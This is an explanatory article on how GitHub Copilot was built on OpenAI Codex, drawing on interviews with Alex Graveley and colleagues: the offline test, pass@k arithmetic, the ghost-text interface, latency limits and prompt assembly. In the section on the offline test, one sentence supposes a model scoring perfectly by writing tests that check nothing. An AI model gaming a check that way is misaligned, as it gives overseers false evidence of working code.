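# Alex Graveley's account of building GitHub Copilot on OpenAI Codex

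## Graveley, Codex and the sources for the story

Alex Graveley is a software engineer and company founder who was chief architect of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code in an editor as the developer types. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, seventeen months before ChatGPT appeared. Copilot became one of the first products to bring a large language model into many people's daily work. In two long interviews since then, Graveley has described how a very small team, which few colleagues believed in, received a code-writing model from OpenAI that failed most of the time, and over about a year turned it into a tool that developers wanted to keep. The improvement came partly from OpenAI's successive models and partly from GitHub's own work on the text that went into the model and the way its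 output appeared on screen.

In Chroma's *Alex Graveley on Building Minion* (2024), Graveley dates their first AI application to 2016. It read the chat between a client and a human personal assistant and suggested a reply, which the assistant could edit or discard, much as programmers later could with Copilot's suggestions. Graveley then left the field, believing that progress in it required a mathematics PhD (they now think this was a mistake), and worked on hCaptcha, a test that websites use to tell people from bots, and on the cryptocurrency MobileCoin. The show notes to No Priors' *What’s Beyond GitHub Copilot* also list the collaborative writing tools Hackpad and Dropbox Paper among Graveley's projects. By 2020 Graveley was at GitHub, and asked to work with OpenAI when the chance came up.

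### How a completion reaches the editor

A language model is a program that continues text. The software first splits the input into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. John Berryman, a researcher who worked on Copilot, says in GitHub's article about its early work with OpenAI's models that such a model is "at its core, just a document completion model".

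A code model is a language model trained largely on programs. In his conference talk *The AI Evolution*, Mario Rodriguez (2023), then GitHub's vice president of product, gives a simple example. A JavaScript file contains one comment, "Return the total price of the items in the cart." In published programs, a comment like that usually sits right above a function that does what the comment describes, so the most likely continuation is a function with a name like cartTotal that sums price times quantity over all the items. The model never runs this code. If the program applies its discounts somewhere else, the proposed function can look sensible and give the wrong total.

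Copilot assembles the prompt, the text that goes into the model, from the file the user is working on and other clues in the editor. Unlike chatbot users, who write their own prompts, most Copilot users never see theirs. Berryman calls the result a "pseudo-document", text arranged so that its natural continuation is the code the developer needs. It has to fit into the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. That window was small in 2021, so much of the engineering went into choosing what to leave out.

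The round trip begins when the developer pauses. An extension in the editor builds the prompt and sends it over the network to a server that runs the model. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that at launch the extension worked only in Microsoft's editor VS Code. The server sends back the model's tokens, and the extension displays them at the cursor as grey "ghost text", a form the team settled on after trying others. The developer presses the tab key to accept the proposed code, called a completion, or ignores it and keeps typing. The latency is the delay between the pause and the completion's appearance. Even a good completion is useless if it arrives after the developer has typed past the spot.

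GitHub could test a new model or a new way of building prompts offline, by running it on stored code without users. Once people were using the product, GitHub could also measure the acceptance rate, the share of displayed completions that developers accept, and retention, the share of people still using the product a set time after installing it. A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee high retention, because developers might accept many short, obvious completions from a tool they switch off within a month.

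### Codex, and the later Codex

Codex was a family of code models that OpenAI derived from GPT-3, its 2020 general-purpose language model, and published in 2021. GitHub says the models were trained on billions of lines of public code. Because they were derived from GPT-3, they could still produce ordinary English.

Copilot shipped with Codex, but its development began with earlier OpenAI models. When the Chroma interviewer asks whether the first model Graveley received was Codex, he says no, "it was a midsize model" that OpenAI had trained on the code it had available. Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub, recalls in GitHub's article that the first code model from OpenAI handled only Python. A JavaScript model and a multilingual one followed, and the team was surprised that the JavaScript model had problems the multilingual one did not.

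It is unclear how large that model was. According to GitHub's article, Codex had more than 170 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about as many as the full GPT-3. But Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Copilot worked only once the team had a model small enough to respond quickly. The two accounts may refer to different models. Friedman's is more plausible for a tool that had to respond during a pause in typing.

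Copilot has since moved off Codex. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* announced a replacement developed by GitHub, OpenAI and Microsoft, with 13% better latency, and Rodriguez said in 2023 that completions had recently moved to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Since 2025, OpenAI has used the name Codex for a coding agent, which takes on whole programming tasks rather than finishing the code at the cursor. Hanson Wang, who helped train the agent's model, calls the name "a great callback to the original Codex model" in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*. Graveley's stories about building Copilot all concern the older models.

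### From GPT-3 to Minion

- May and June 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3. Friedman dates this to May and GitHub's article to June, and both are defensible, since the research paper came out at the end of May and outside programmers got access in June.
- August 2020: a paper titled *An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?* circulates inside GitHub. Rodriguez, who considers it a catalyst for Copilot, names its writers only as "Oege, Albert" and a few others, evidently Oege de Moor and Albert Ziegler.
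- 29 June 2021: GitHub (2021) announces the technical preview of Copilot, "powered by OpenAI Codex".
- 21 June 2022: GitHub (2022) makes Copilot generally available to individual developers, for $10 a month or $100 a year. Verified students and the maintainers of popular open-source projects pay nothing.
- After general availability: Graveley leaves to found Minion AI, which was still in stealth when they appeared on No Priors in March 2023.

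Graveley told Chroma that about twelve months passed between the first weak model and the release, which fits these dates. On launch day, Friedman wrote on Hacker News that GitHub had been building Copilot with OpenAI "for the last year", and that hundreds of developers were already using it internally every day. Friedman's post is better evidence on this point than a later interview because it dates from the launch.

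Graveley had the idea for Minion before Copilot existed. They had wanted a computer to do a personal assistant's errands since 2016, and by 2022 they thought the models were good enough. When a user asks Minion for a hotel room, for example, the software gives a model the current web page and the conversation so far. The model then outputs the next step, which can be a click, an entry in a form, or a question for the user. Graveley made most of their public comments about Copilot while working on Minion, and their choice of topics reflects that work.

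### Two interviews, both from memory

Graveley gave the earlier of the two interviews in March 2023, to the podcast *No Priors*. The startup investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil host it, and Guo's investment firm, Conviction, publishes it. According to the timestamps in the show notes, about fifteen minutes of the episode deal with GitHub and Copilot. The source for what Graveley said in those minutes is a third party's written paraphrase. It gives Graveley's points but not the exact words, so it cannot support a quotation or an argument that depends on particular wording. The paraphrase is somewhat trustworthy because it also covers the Chroma interview, and its summaries of the Copilot story there agree with the transcript.

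The Chroma interview is the better source. Anton Troynikov of Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, recorded it on 3 July 2024, and Chroma published it three weeks later with a full transcript. Most of the conversation is about Minion. Graveley brings up Copilot to illustrate lessons for other people building AI products, above all that they should keep going when a model gets nearly everything wrong. Few people, Graveley says, will look at a 5% success rate and believe that it can reach 70 or 80%. That may well be true, but someone telling a story to make this point will tend to describe steady progress and leave out the failed attempts. Graveley was also speaking three to four years after the events, and gives success rates as rough ranges.

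Friedman's uncertainty about Copilot's launch date shows the risk of relying on memory for this kind of detail. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, a stage interview from 2026, the host Patrick Collison says that Copilot launched in 2020. Friedman agrees, then adds, "Not sure actually." Copilot launched in 2021, and Friedman himself had announced it. Transcripts also introduce errors. The transcript of Friedman's conversation with Patel misspells Graveley's surname and makes another engineer's name unrecognizable. A dated post or a piece of software, where one exists, should count for more than anyone's recollection, including Graveley's.

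### Who created Copilot

Chroma introduces Graveley as "creator of GitHub Copilot". Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, gives Oege de Moor the same title in *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*. Collison introduced Friedman to the Stripe audience as "the creator, the architect behind GitHub Copilot". Aftandilian (2024), in *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)*, writes that GitHub Next, GitHub's research team, "created the original GitHub Copilot with OpenAI".

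Three of these four come from hosts introducing a guest, and hosts tend to be generous with credit. The guests claim less. De Moor, a former Oxford professor who came to GitHub when it bought the security company Semmle, says he "had the opportunity to found the Copilot project" there. Friedman describes seeing GPT-3, contacting Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at OpenAI, and then putting a couple of engineers on a prototype. One was Graveley, and the other was the person with the mangled name, who had joined through an acquisition and so was probably de Moor. Friedman also credits "Alex" with one of the ideas that made completions work in the editor, though he qualifies this with "I think". Graveley mostly says "we" when talking to Chroma.

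These statements conflict much less than the titles do. De Moor helped write the August 2020 paper and founded the project, Friedman brought in OpenAI and backed the work as chief executive, and Graveley was, in No Priors' description, the principal engineer and chief architect. "Chief architect" is a fair name for Graveley's large role. Calling any one of the three the "creator" leaves out too many people, starting with the OpenAI researchers who trained the models.

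Graveley exaggerated when they told Chroma that "no one else wanted to do it" and that no one else at the time believed in AI. The August 2020 paper had several writers, and GitHub's own chief executive was pushing for a product. But other accounts support Graveley's memory of the general mood. Rodriguez says that many people at GitHub answered the paper's question with "fiction". Ziegler remembers that before GPT-3, somebody would suggest general code generation every six months or so and always be told it was too difficult. No one disputes that the team was small, and one of Aftandilian's slides on organizational lessons reads "A small team can build a big thing".

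## Graveley's own account: from a weak model to a usable one

At GitHub in 2020, Graveley ran into doubts about AI applications in general. Graveley told Chroma that most people believed such applications "just never work" because the output was bad, the scope was too narrow, or nobody would pay for the feature. OpenAI then sent over a midsize model that it had trained in case something came of it. The model probably changed few minds, since it wrote a correct function only about 6 to 8% of the time when Graveley's team asked for one.

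The next version reached 15%. Graveley remembers the figure then rising in small jumps through the thirties, forties and fifties, and reaching 60 to 70% by the time Copilot shipped, about a year after the first model arrived.

Graveley credits the improvement to better models from OpenAI and better prompts from GitHub. GitHub did not fine-tune the models (train them further on its own examples) in that period. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from prompts. The team may have measured this by running its old prompts on each new model, but Graveley gives no breakdown. Fine-tuning came later. By 2023 GitHub was describing work on training Codex on a customer's own code, and it trained the newer completion models described in *The road to better completions* on nearly ten million repositories.

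### The offline test

The percentages come from an offline test that Graveley calls "probably the craziest eval you can imagine". It went roughly like this:

1. Download a random Python repository (a project's folder of code) that includes tests written for pytest, a common testing tool.
2. Run the tests and pick one that passes.
3. Delete the body of a function.
4. Have the model write a new body.
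5. Run the test again. A pass counts as a success and anything else as a failure.

Suppose a project has a function that turns an article's title into a web address, and a test that checks that "Hello World" becomes "hello-world". The team deletes the lines inside the function and the model writes new ones. The model scores a point if the test passes, even if the new lines look nothing like the originals.

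Graveley's wording leaves it unclear which function's body the team deleted. They say the team would "take a random pytest" and then "blank out the body", which literally means the body of the test. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Graveley*, a written summary of Graveley's interviews, reads it that way. But this would be a very poor way to evaluate a model, because a pytest function with nothing useful in it passes. A model could get a perfect score by writing tests that check nothing, whereas Graveley remembers the early models nearly always failing.

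One of Aftandilian's slides shows the same procedure: clone the repository, install it, run the tests, select targets, query the model, rerun the tests. The slide lists the targets separately from the tests, which fits the more sensible reading, but it doesn't define a target. ZenML's *Building Robust Evaluation Systems for GitHub Copilot* explains this step. It summarises a talk by two former Copilot engineers, John Berryman and Shawn Simister, apparently the session that Maven lists as *How Evals Made GitHub Copilot Happen* (2025). They described removing a function's implementation while keeping its name, its inputs, the code around it and its docstring (the comment that explains what the function does). Then they ran that function's own tests. So the model was almost certainly rewriting working code, and the project's tests determined whether it had succeeded.

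According to the talk, the team chose functions with the help of a coverage tool, which records the lines that each test runs and so let the engineers match functions with tests. A function qualified only if it had a docstring, was short enough for an early model to have a chance of writing it, and had at least one test that ran enough of its lines. The repositories also had to be newer than the model's training data, since otherwise the model might recite a function it had seen. OpenAI gave GitHub lists of what had gone into training. Newer repositories tend to be small, though, and these didn't quite resemble users' code, a problem the engineers never fully solved.

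Simister joined just after the beta launch, so some of these rules may have been introduced after the test Graveley remembers. If similar rules applied at launch, the 60 to 70% figure is a success rate on short, documented functions with tests, and it would be lower on code in general. If the team tightened its rules during the year, part of the rise came from easier questions. Graveley is also slightly inconsistent about the starting point, putting it at 6 to 8% and saying a minute later that in the beginning the model always failed.

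Still, these are memories of measurements, so they are more reliable than memories of impressions. The evaluation was the first Copilot code the team wrote, according to *Evaluating LLM Applications*, a chapter from an O'Reilly book by former Copilot engineers. A team that scored every change from the start probably wasn't badly wrong about whether Copilot was improving. GitHub has since expanded the method. It later reported more than 4,000 offline tests and a set of about 100 repositories that its engineers break on purpose to see whether a model can repair them.

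### Ten tries at 7%

With the first model, the team would generate a function about ten times, run the test on each version and see which one was right. Some arithmetic shows why this was tempting. If each attempt has a 7% chance of being correct, it has a 93% chance of being wrong. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.93^10, or about 48%. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

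1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%.

Given ten tries, a model that nearly always fails on a single try succeeds at least once about half the time. For the second model, which succeeds on 15% of tries, the same calculation gives 80%.

The difficulty is finding the correct answer. Ten attempts, each with a 7% chance of being correct, contain 0.7 correct answers on average, and a batch that has any usually has exactly one. GitHub's engineers had a test to identify it, but a developer writing a new function usually has no test yet and would have to read all ten versions, with about an even chance that none is correct. Graveley's team tried interfaces that listed the options, without success, and he remembers thinking that the whole thing was pointless.

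### HumanEval and GitHub's self-contained problems

OpenAI ran into the same problem with Codex. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented the model that July, about a week after Copilot's preview, along with a new test called HumanEval. It has 164 programming problems, some comparable to simple interview questions. The model gets a function's first line and docstring and has to write a body that passes the problem's tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to many published problems were already available.

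GPT-3 solved none of the problems on its first try, and the largest Codex model in the paper solved 28.8%. That model had 12 billion parameters. This fits Friedman's memory of a small, fast model better than the 170 billion parameters in GitHub's article, although Copilot ran on a separate production version.

Chen and colleagues also measured what happens with more tries. For each problem they generated 200 answers and counted the correct ones, c. The chance that a random pick of k answers includes at least one correct answer is then

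1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Averaging this over all the problems gives a score called pass@k. In the comparison table of *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), the 12-billion-parameter Codex scores 28.8% with one try, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred.

The simple formula from the last section would predict 97% for ten tries, which is far too high because it assumes that every problem has the same odds of being solved. Three of the examples in the paper have success rates per try of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. With ten tries, the first is almost certain to be solved and the second rises to about 84%, but the third reaches only 5%. More tries help most on problems of medium difficulty and very little on hard ones. The same must have been true of GitHub's first model, so 52% is a ceiling, and the real benefit of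 ten tries was probably much smaller.

When there are no tests for choosing among the model's answers, the software can choose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Chen and colleagues tried this with a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct standalone functions. A single answer from it was right 37.7% of the time. Choosing the most probable of a hundred answers raised that to 44.5%, much less than the 77.5% they got by using the tests to choose. They had autocomplete tools in mind, where they wanted to show the user one completion "so as to not overwhelm them".

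In another early test, GitHub's researchers crowdsourced self-contained coding problems and gave them to OpenAI's model. Albert Ziegler recalls that it solved about half at first and soon more than 90%, which made the test too easy to be useful.

| Test | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graveley's offline test | Rewrite a function from a real project | 6–8% | 60–70% at launch |
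| HumanEval | Write a standalone function from its description | 0% (GPT-3) | 28.8% (Codex, one try) |
| GitHub's self-contained problems | Solve short crowdsourced problems | about 50% | over 90% |

These numbers all date from 2020 and 2021, but they come from different tests, so each is useful for little beyond following progress on its own test. GitHub's account implies that the model which solved half of the crowdsourced problems was GPT-3, which scored zero on HumanEval. If so, nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in problems. Graveley's launch figure is more than twice the Codex score published about a week later, but that doesn't mean Copilot's model was twice as good. A function in a real project comes with hints, such as neighbouring functions written in the same style, and many real functions are trivial. The project's tests may also let wrong code through. On the other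 hand, real functions depend on other parts of the project that the model may not be given, while HumanEval's are self-contained. Graveley also doesn't say whether the 60 to 70% allowed one try per function or several, and the Codex results show that this can make a large difference.

### Lessons for other builders

Graveley's first piece of advice is to persist through low scores. The team was stuck at 15%, and Graveley describes the feeling as "this is never going to work, there's no way out". Graveley says that is when to start trying random things.

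One success can't show that this is good advice, because we rarely hear from teams that persisted at 5% and stayed there. Aftandilian's slides include the heading "Be disciplined in project selection and continuation", followed by two gravestones for a project called SpecLang. Graveley's team also had better reasons for hope than most. OpenAI kept sending stronger models, and scores on this kind of task rise quite predictably with model size: in the survey's table, Codex goes from 2% on HumanEval at 12 million parameters to 13% at 300 million and 29% at 12 billion. The offline test could also detect gains too small for users to notice. Johan Rosenkilde, a researcher at GitHub, says that users couldn't really feel the improvements in OpenAI's models until the third iteration of Codex. I would read Graveley's advice more narrowly, as advice to persist while you have a measurement that is easy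 to run and some reason to expect the results to improve.

The same measurement makes trial and error workable rather than just guesswork. Graveley thinks some engineers never manage the move from software they can reason about to software they have to experiment with. Alireza Goudarzi, another GitHub researcher, agrees that nobody can troubleshoot a model's bad suggestion "in the typical engineering way". According to the O'Reilly chapter, an offline test let the team at least sort its experiments into improvements, mistakes and changes that made no difference.

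Graveley thinks of a language model as a function approximator. A function is any rule that turns an input into an output, and the model learns an approximate version of the rule from examples. Given a new input, it finds roughly the closest examples it has seen and interpolates between them. On this view, developers can fix a bad output by changing the prompt or training the model on more examples. Minion, for instance, kept filling in forms with the name John Doe. Graveley's team first added a line to the prompt marking the user's name as undefined, which got the model to ask for it. They then trained the model on the good outputs so that it would ask without the hint.

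The metaphor fits the gap between GPT-3 and Codex on HumanEval, since the main difference between them was more training on code. It is less useful for predicting failures. Chen and colleagues found that Codex struggled with docstrings that describe long chains of operations, even though each operation may be familiar. The metaphor gives no way to tell in advance whether such a chain is close to the examples or far from them. Graveley offers it only as a useful simplification.

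They also advise keeping tasks small because errors compound over long chains of model calls. If a system makes five calls in a row and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or about 59%. After ten calls it is 35%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them along the way. Copilot largely avoided the problem because a developer could check each completion before the next one, and Minion stops to ask the user questions. Better models also make larger tasks sensible. At 99% per step, it takes fifty steps for the chance of getting everything right to fall to about 61%. GitHub now evaluates Copilot on whole software tasks with many steps, which would have been hopeless with the models of 2020.

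Graveley also believes that people react to proposals more than they plan. While working on Copilot, the team tried having users say what they wanted before the model generated anything, and concluded that people generally don't think that far ahead. The weak models could explain this result just as well, since someone who carefully describes a function and usually gets a wrong answer will soon stop describing functions. Many developers now give coding agents written instructions, and Minion also starts from a written request. Graveley's experience with Minion supports the more modest claim that people know their goal but not the details. When the team gave its human trainers complete task descriptions at the outset, the data was unrealistic, because real users work out much of what they want as they go.

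Graveley argues that reacting works because programmers can tell whether a piece of code is right much sooner than they could find it among all the possibilities. This is true of a short completion in familiar code, but it holds less reliably when the code is long or the error is subtle. Wrong code can look very much like the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues compared Codex's answers with reference solutions using BLEU, a score for how closely two texts match, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Berryman and Simister's team found a related limit when it used GPT-4 to judge the answers of Copilot's later chat feature. With general instructions, details such as the placement of braces skewed the model's judgments. It became reliable once the engineers gave it specific questions, such as whether a set of tests included one for an empty list.

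### Malicious use

According to Antoine Buteau's paraphrase, Graveley said on No Priors that they were more immediately worried about malicious people using AI than about AI itself killing humanity, though they appreciated that others study the second danger. They also liked the idea of stress-testing society's defences, including better detection of spam and automated impersonation. This concern about misuse fits their earlier work on hCaptcha. The show notes confirm that the episode covered stress-testing, but not what Graveley said about it.

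## What colleagues and the software show about the design

Graveley told Chroma a lot about test scores but little about how Copilot came to look the way it does. Nat Friedman, GitHub's former chief executive, fills much of that gap in his conversation with Patel, where he goes through the prototypes in order and explains what was wrong with each.

### From a chatbot to grey text

Friedman first thought of building a chatbot to answer programming questions, like Stack Overflow (a site where programmers answer each other's questions) with a model writing the answers. The team built it, and the demos were excellent. In use, as Friedman remembers it, a quarter of the answers were superb and the rest were useless. A demo can hide this failure rate because the presenter chooses questions that work. Each bad answer also wastes the user's time, because they have to stop work, write out a question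 and read the reply before finding out.

The team then moved into the editor and tried generating whole functions. The developer pressed a key, waited, and got several versions of the function's body to choose from. Friedman thinks the team also hoped to use those choices as feedback to improve the model. But reading several blocks of unfamiliar code took effort, and usually none of them was good or the developer couldn't tell which one was.

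Ryan Salva, then a vice president of product at GitHub, describes what must be the same experiment in Lenny's Podcast's *The role of AI in product development* (2022). He remembers a side panel that offered whole functions and pulled the developer's attention away from the cursor. This is consistent with Graveley's memory of listing the model's attempts and letting people pick. All three agree that this interface failed, so it is one of the better-supported episodes in the story.

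Parth Thakkar, a programmer who publishes as thakkarparth007, reverse-engineered version 1.57 of the Copilot extension and found that it still had a separate panel that requested ten completions by default. The ordinary ghost text requested between one and three.

Single-line completions did better. The team put them in the drop-down menu that VS Code already used for IntelliSense, its conventional autocomplete, which lists things like an object's methods. Friedman calls this version "definitely pretty good", but the menu wasn't quite right, and the team could no longer offer completions longer than a line.

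The team then adopted grey text for Copilot's suggestions. Friedman cites Gmail, which was already finishing people's sentences this way, as the model, but he doesn't say whose idea it was to copy it. He mentions Gmail right after crediting Graveley with the rule for a completion's length, so readers could easily credit Graveley with both ideas. Salva says the team chose grey italics because they suggested something ephemeral.

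In Syntax's *Supper Club × Matt Rothenberg and Idan Gazit on Github Next*, Matt Rothenberg and Idan Gazit of GitHub Next recall other attempts at the design. Gazit counts about five ways of showing completions, including one where the developer accepted or rejected each in turn, as on Tinder. Rothenberg first saw Copilot at a job interview, as a web page with a text box on the left and an empty box on the right. Somebody typed the start of a Python function and pressed a submit button, and code appeared in the box on the right. Rothenberg thought it was cool but couldn't see who would open a browser tab to finish a function.

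The person giving that demo appears in the transcript as "Ugo", evidently Oege de Moor. This also helps decipher the garbled name "SkyUga" in Friedman's interview, which sounds a lot like "this guy Oege" when read aloud.

Ghost text suited an unreliable model because a developer needs little more than a glance to dismiss a wrong completion. A model that is right a third of the time is infuriating as a chatbot but could still be decent at autocomplete. The better interface therefore lowered the score that Copilot needed, which complicates Graveley's account because he mainly credits the rising scores. Rodriguez lists ghost text first among four reasons for Copilot's success, ahead of speed, the model and prompt engineering. In a GitHub Next talk published by IT Revolution, Copilot is described as succeeding "on the back of ghost text".

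However, the team tried the chatbot with an early model and ghost text with a later one, so it never tested the effect of the interface separately from that of the model. Gazit argues that the original Codex lacked the conversational ability for chat, which only became good with bigger models. GitHub eventually shipped a chat feature, so Friedman's first idea may have been premature rather than bad.

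### One line or a whole block

Copilot still needed a way to decide how much code to propose as ghost text. Friedman thinks it was Graveley who suggested using the cursor's position in the abstract syntax tree, which represents a program by its grammar. A function, for example, contains a name, inputs and a body, and the body contains statements, which may have bodies of their own. Copilot proposes a whole block if the cursor is at the beginning of one, and otherwise finishes the line.

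Suppose a developer has typed this and pressed return:

```python
def average(values):
```

The function has no body yet, so the cursor is at the beginning of a block. Copilot asks the model for enough tokens to fill it and might show:

```python
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

If the developer ignores that and types `total = sum(`, the cursor is mid-line, so Copilot proposes only `values)`, although the model could easily have continued to the return statement. The developer never chooses between the two modes. Friedman calls the rule a heuristic, and it probably couldn't be more than that, because half-written code often breaks the grammar that the tree depends on.

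The rule brought back the long completions that the drop-down menu had prevented, and offered them when the developer had named the function but hadn't yet settled on how to write it. It also saved time, because a model that writes one token at a time finishes a line much sooner than a block.

Friedman credits Graveley with this idea, but qualifies it with "I think". Buteau's paraphrase of the No Priors interview gives some support, because in it Graveley explains the move from lines to blocks by saying that a developer can judge whether a block does what they intended. This shows that Graveley cared about blocks, though in the paraphrase the move is credited to the team.

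### The change to VS Code

An extension can only do what the editor's programming interface (API) allows, and when GitHub started, VS Code had no way to display ghost text. According to Gazit, the existing functions for decorating code couldn't display it, and multi-line text was a particular problem. To show it, the editor has to push the real lines down without changing the file until the developer presses tab.

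GitHub asked the VS Code team for help and got it, as Salva also says. Aman Sanger, a founder of the rival editor Cursor, had heard the same story and told Latent Space that VS Code's developers had to change the editor's own source code. Sanger found this "scary" because a start-up couldn't expect the same help, and gave it as one reason for building a separate editor. Microsoft owns both GitHub and VS Code, which presumably made GitHub's request easier, but Rothenberg says such requests have had only limited success.

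The VS Code team later opened this feature to all extensions. Its announcement, *API InlineCompletions Finalised*, describes completions that extensions can show in grey, separately from the drop-down menu. In November 2025, according to the VS Code Blog, the team also made Copilot's ghost text code open source. Ghost text has outlasted Codex by years. In September 2026, the VS Code Blog described how GitHub had refined it for a new Copilot model.

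### Two hundred milliseconds

Buteau paraphrases Graveley as saying that a completion is no longer useful once the developer has typed past it. For a developer typing five characters a second, or roughly 60 words a minute, a completion that takes 200 milliseconds arrives one character late. One that takes half a second arrives two or three characters late, and one that takes two seconds arrives ten characters late, by which time the developer may be on a different word.

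The extension can still show some late completions, mainly those that match what the developer was typing anyway. Thakkar found that it adapts a completion when the developer keeps typing. If the developer had typed `re` when the request went out, the model proposed `turn total`, and the line now reads `retu`, the extension can show `rn total`. If the developer was typing `result` instead, it can't use the completion.

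A developer also has to pause long enough to see a completion. If the developer stops for 400 milliseconds between two lines, a completion that takes 200 milliseconds leaves 200 to notice it, but one that takes 500 arrives too late to be seen.

Buteau also reports that Graveley's team looked into network delays in different regions. Gazit recalls that during the rollout, GitHub didn't have GPUs (the chips that run the models) in every region, and developers outside the United States accepted far fewer completions. Sending the prompt across the Atlantic and the completion back added a few hundred milliseconds, and by then people had continued typing. GitHub's offline test would have missed this problem because the completions themselves were fine.

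Salva said in September 2022 that GitHub had run experiments on how long a delay developers would tolerate, and that the best figure seemed to be around 200 milliseconds. Gazit recalls a target of 100 milliseconds but warns against relying on the number. Rodriguez says that Codex often responded in under 100 milliseconds, and that servers in Japan, Europe and North America often kept the wait for the first output to about 150. The three may have been timing different parts of the delay, and none of the figures clearly dates from the 2021 preview, but all three describe delays of a few tenths of a second at most.

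That limit constrained the choice of model. A model like Codex uses all its parameters to write each token, so a model with 175 billion parameters does about fifteen times as much computation per token as one with 12 billion. If the smaller model can write a line in 100 milliseconds, the larger one needs about a second and a half on the same hardware. Spreading the computation over more chips helps, but Salva says GitHub was already struggling to get enough chips. Friedman describes the model they settled on as "small enough to be low latency, but big enough to be accurate".

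Thakkar turned on detailed logging in the extension and found that the model was called "cushman-ml", which suggests it was the smaller of those two sizes, at least by the time of Thakkar's analysis.

The extension also saves time and computing power by making fewer requests. Thakkar found that it waits when the developer is typing fast, and reuses earlier results where it can. In the middle of a line, it sends a request only if the rest of the line is just spaces, closing brackets and similar characters. It then estimates whether a request is worthwhile, using a small statistical model (a logistic regression) with eleven inputs, such as the programming language and whether the developer accepted the last completion. It doesn't send the request if the score is below 15%.

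One input to the logistic regression is the last character before the cursor. An opening parenthesis adds 0.932 to the total that the model converts into a probability, while a closing one subtracts 0.999. The difference of 1.931 multiplies the odds by e^1.931, or about 7, so a position that scores 10% after a closing parenthesis would score about 43% after an opening one, all else being equal. This makes sense because code is unfinished after an opening parenthesis.

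Other engineers built the later serving system. David Cheney led work on the Copilot proxy, the service that passes requests between editors and models. In a November 2024 conference talk, *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day*, Cheney gave an average response time of under 200 milliseconds. Four hundred million requests a day averages about 4,600 a second. ZenML's summary of the talk gives a peak of about 8,000 a second, when the European afternoon overlaps with the American working day.

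The same summary describes a system for cancelling requests. When a developer keeps typing, the request in progress is often useless, and continuing to process it wastes scarce GPU time. Copilot uses HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol that lets many requests share one connection. The editor can cancel one request and send the next without reconnecting, which would require extra trips across the network. Graveley had noticed the problem of late completions years earlier, but there is no evidence that they designed this solution.

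### What went into the prompt

Graveley says the team improved its prompts a lot before launch, but he doesn't say how. Most of the detailed evidence comes from later sources. According to GitHub's 2023 article *How GitHub Copilot is getting better at understanding your code*, the first version of Copilot treated only the current file as relevant. Models fast enough for Copilot could take in about 6,000 characters, perhaps 150 lines of code, so even one file often didn't fit.

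Thakkar's post includes a complete prompt from the end of 2022 or soon after (it mentions ChatGPT, which came out that November). The developer is editing `app.py`, part of a small web application, and has just written a line that gets a predicted name for a piece of code. The extension assembled the following:

- a comment giving the file's path, 23 characters long
- a snippet from another file in the project, `predictions.py`, turned into comments and introduced with the words "Compare this snippet from", 2,196 characters
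- the code before the cursor, 923 characters
- separately, the code after the cursor, which is two lines that start the application

About 70% of the text before the cursor came from a file that the developer wasn't editing. This completion may not have needed that text, because the function just above in `app.py` ends by returning its result as JSON, a standard data format, and the natural next line does the same with the name. The snippet from `predictions.py` would help more if the developer were about to call one of that file's functions.

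To find such snippets, the extension slides a window of 60 lines through other files in the same programming language. It compares each window with the current file using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a window contains 40 different words, the current file contains 60, and 20 appear in both, the similarity is 20/80, or 25%. The extension takes the most similar window from each file. The measure is crude, since it ignores word order and what the code does, but it is very fast to compute. GitHub's researchers got the best completions by setting a very low bar for including a match, since even a poor match was better than none.

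GitHub calls this feature "neighboring tabs" because it searches the files open in the editor. GitHub reports that the feature raised acceptance by 5% in relative terms, for example from 20 completions in every 100 to 21. In live tests that gave different users different versions, adding the code after the cursor raised acceptance by 10%, which would be from 20 to 22. Both gains are modest, and neither measures the effect of the prompt work that Graveley remembers, which came earlier and dealt with a single file.

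To use the code after the cursor, Copilot needed a new kind of model as well as a new prompt. A plain language model only continues text, so it has no natural place for code that comes later. Fill-in-the-middle models learn to write the text between a given beginning and end. In the version Thakkar examined, the extension reserved 15% of the prompt by default for the code after the cursor.

GitHub says that before this, Copilot ignored everything after the cursor, but Gazit remembers the software using the syntax tree to find relevant code below the cursor and move it above, so that the file ended at the cursor. For example, if a developer was writing a function at the top of a file that would use a `Customer` class defined at the bottom, moving the class up would let the model see which fields a customer has.

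The extension may contain a trace of this. Thakkar found an option to include "sibling functions" (other functions from the same file). The code switched this option off whenever it reserved space for text after the cursor, as one would expect if fill-in-the-middle had replaced an older workaround. Thakkar wasn't sure whether the option was a leftover or a plan for the future, and Gazit hadn't worked much on the production code. Still, Gazit's account is specific enough that GitHub's article probably simplifies the history.

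Both additions arrived between the June 2021 preview and Thakkar's analysis. Graveley left after June 2022 and may have worked on either feature or neither. The cancellation system and the worldwide servers appear only in talks from 2023 and 2024.

### Diffs and training data

According to Buteau's paraphrase, Graveley also said that earlier versions of code and diffs helped Copilot. A diff records the lines that a programmer removed and added. One of Buteau's sentences mentions "prompting and training context", which leaves it unclear whether the diffs were used in prompts, training or both, but Buteau writes in another that the model learned from GitHub's code and diffs.

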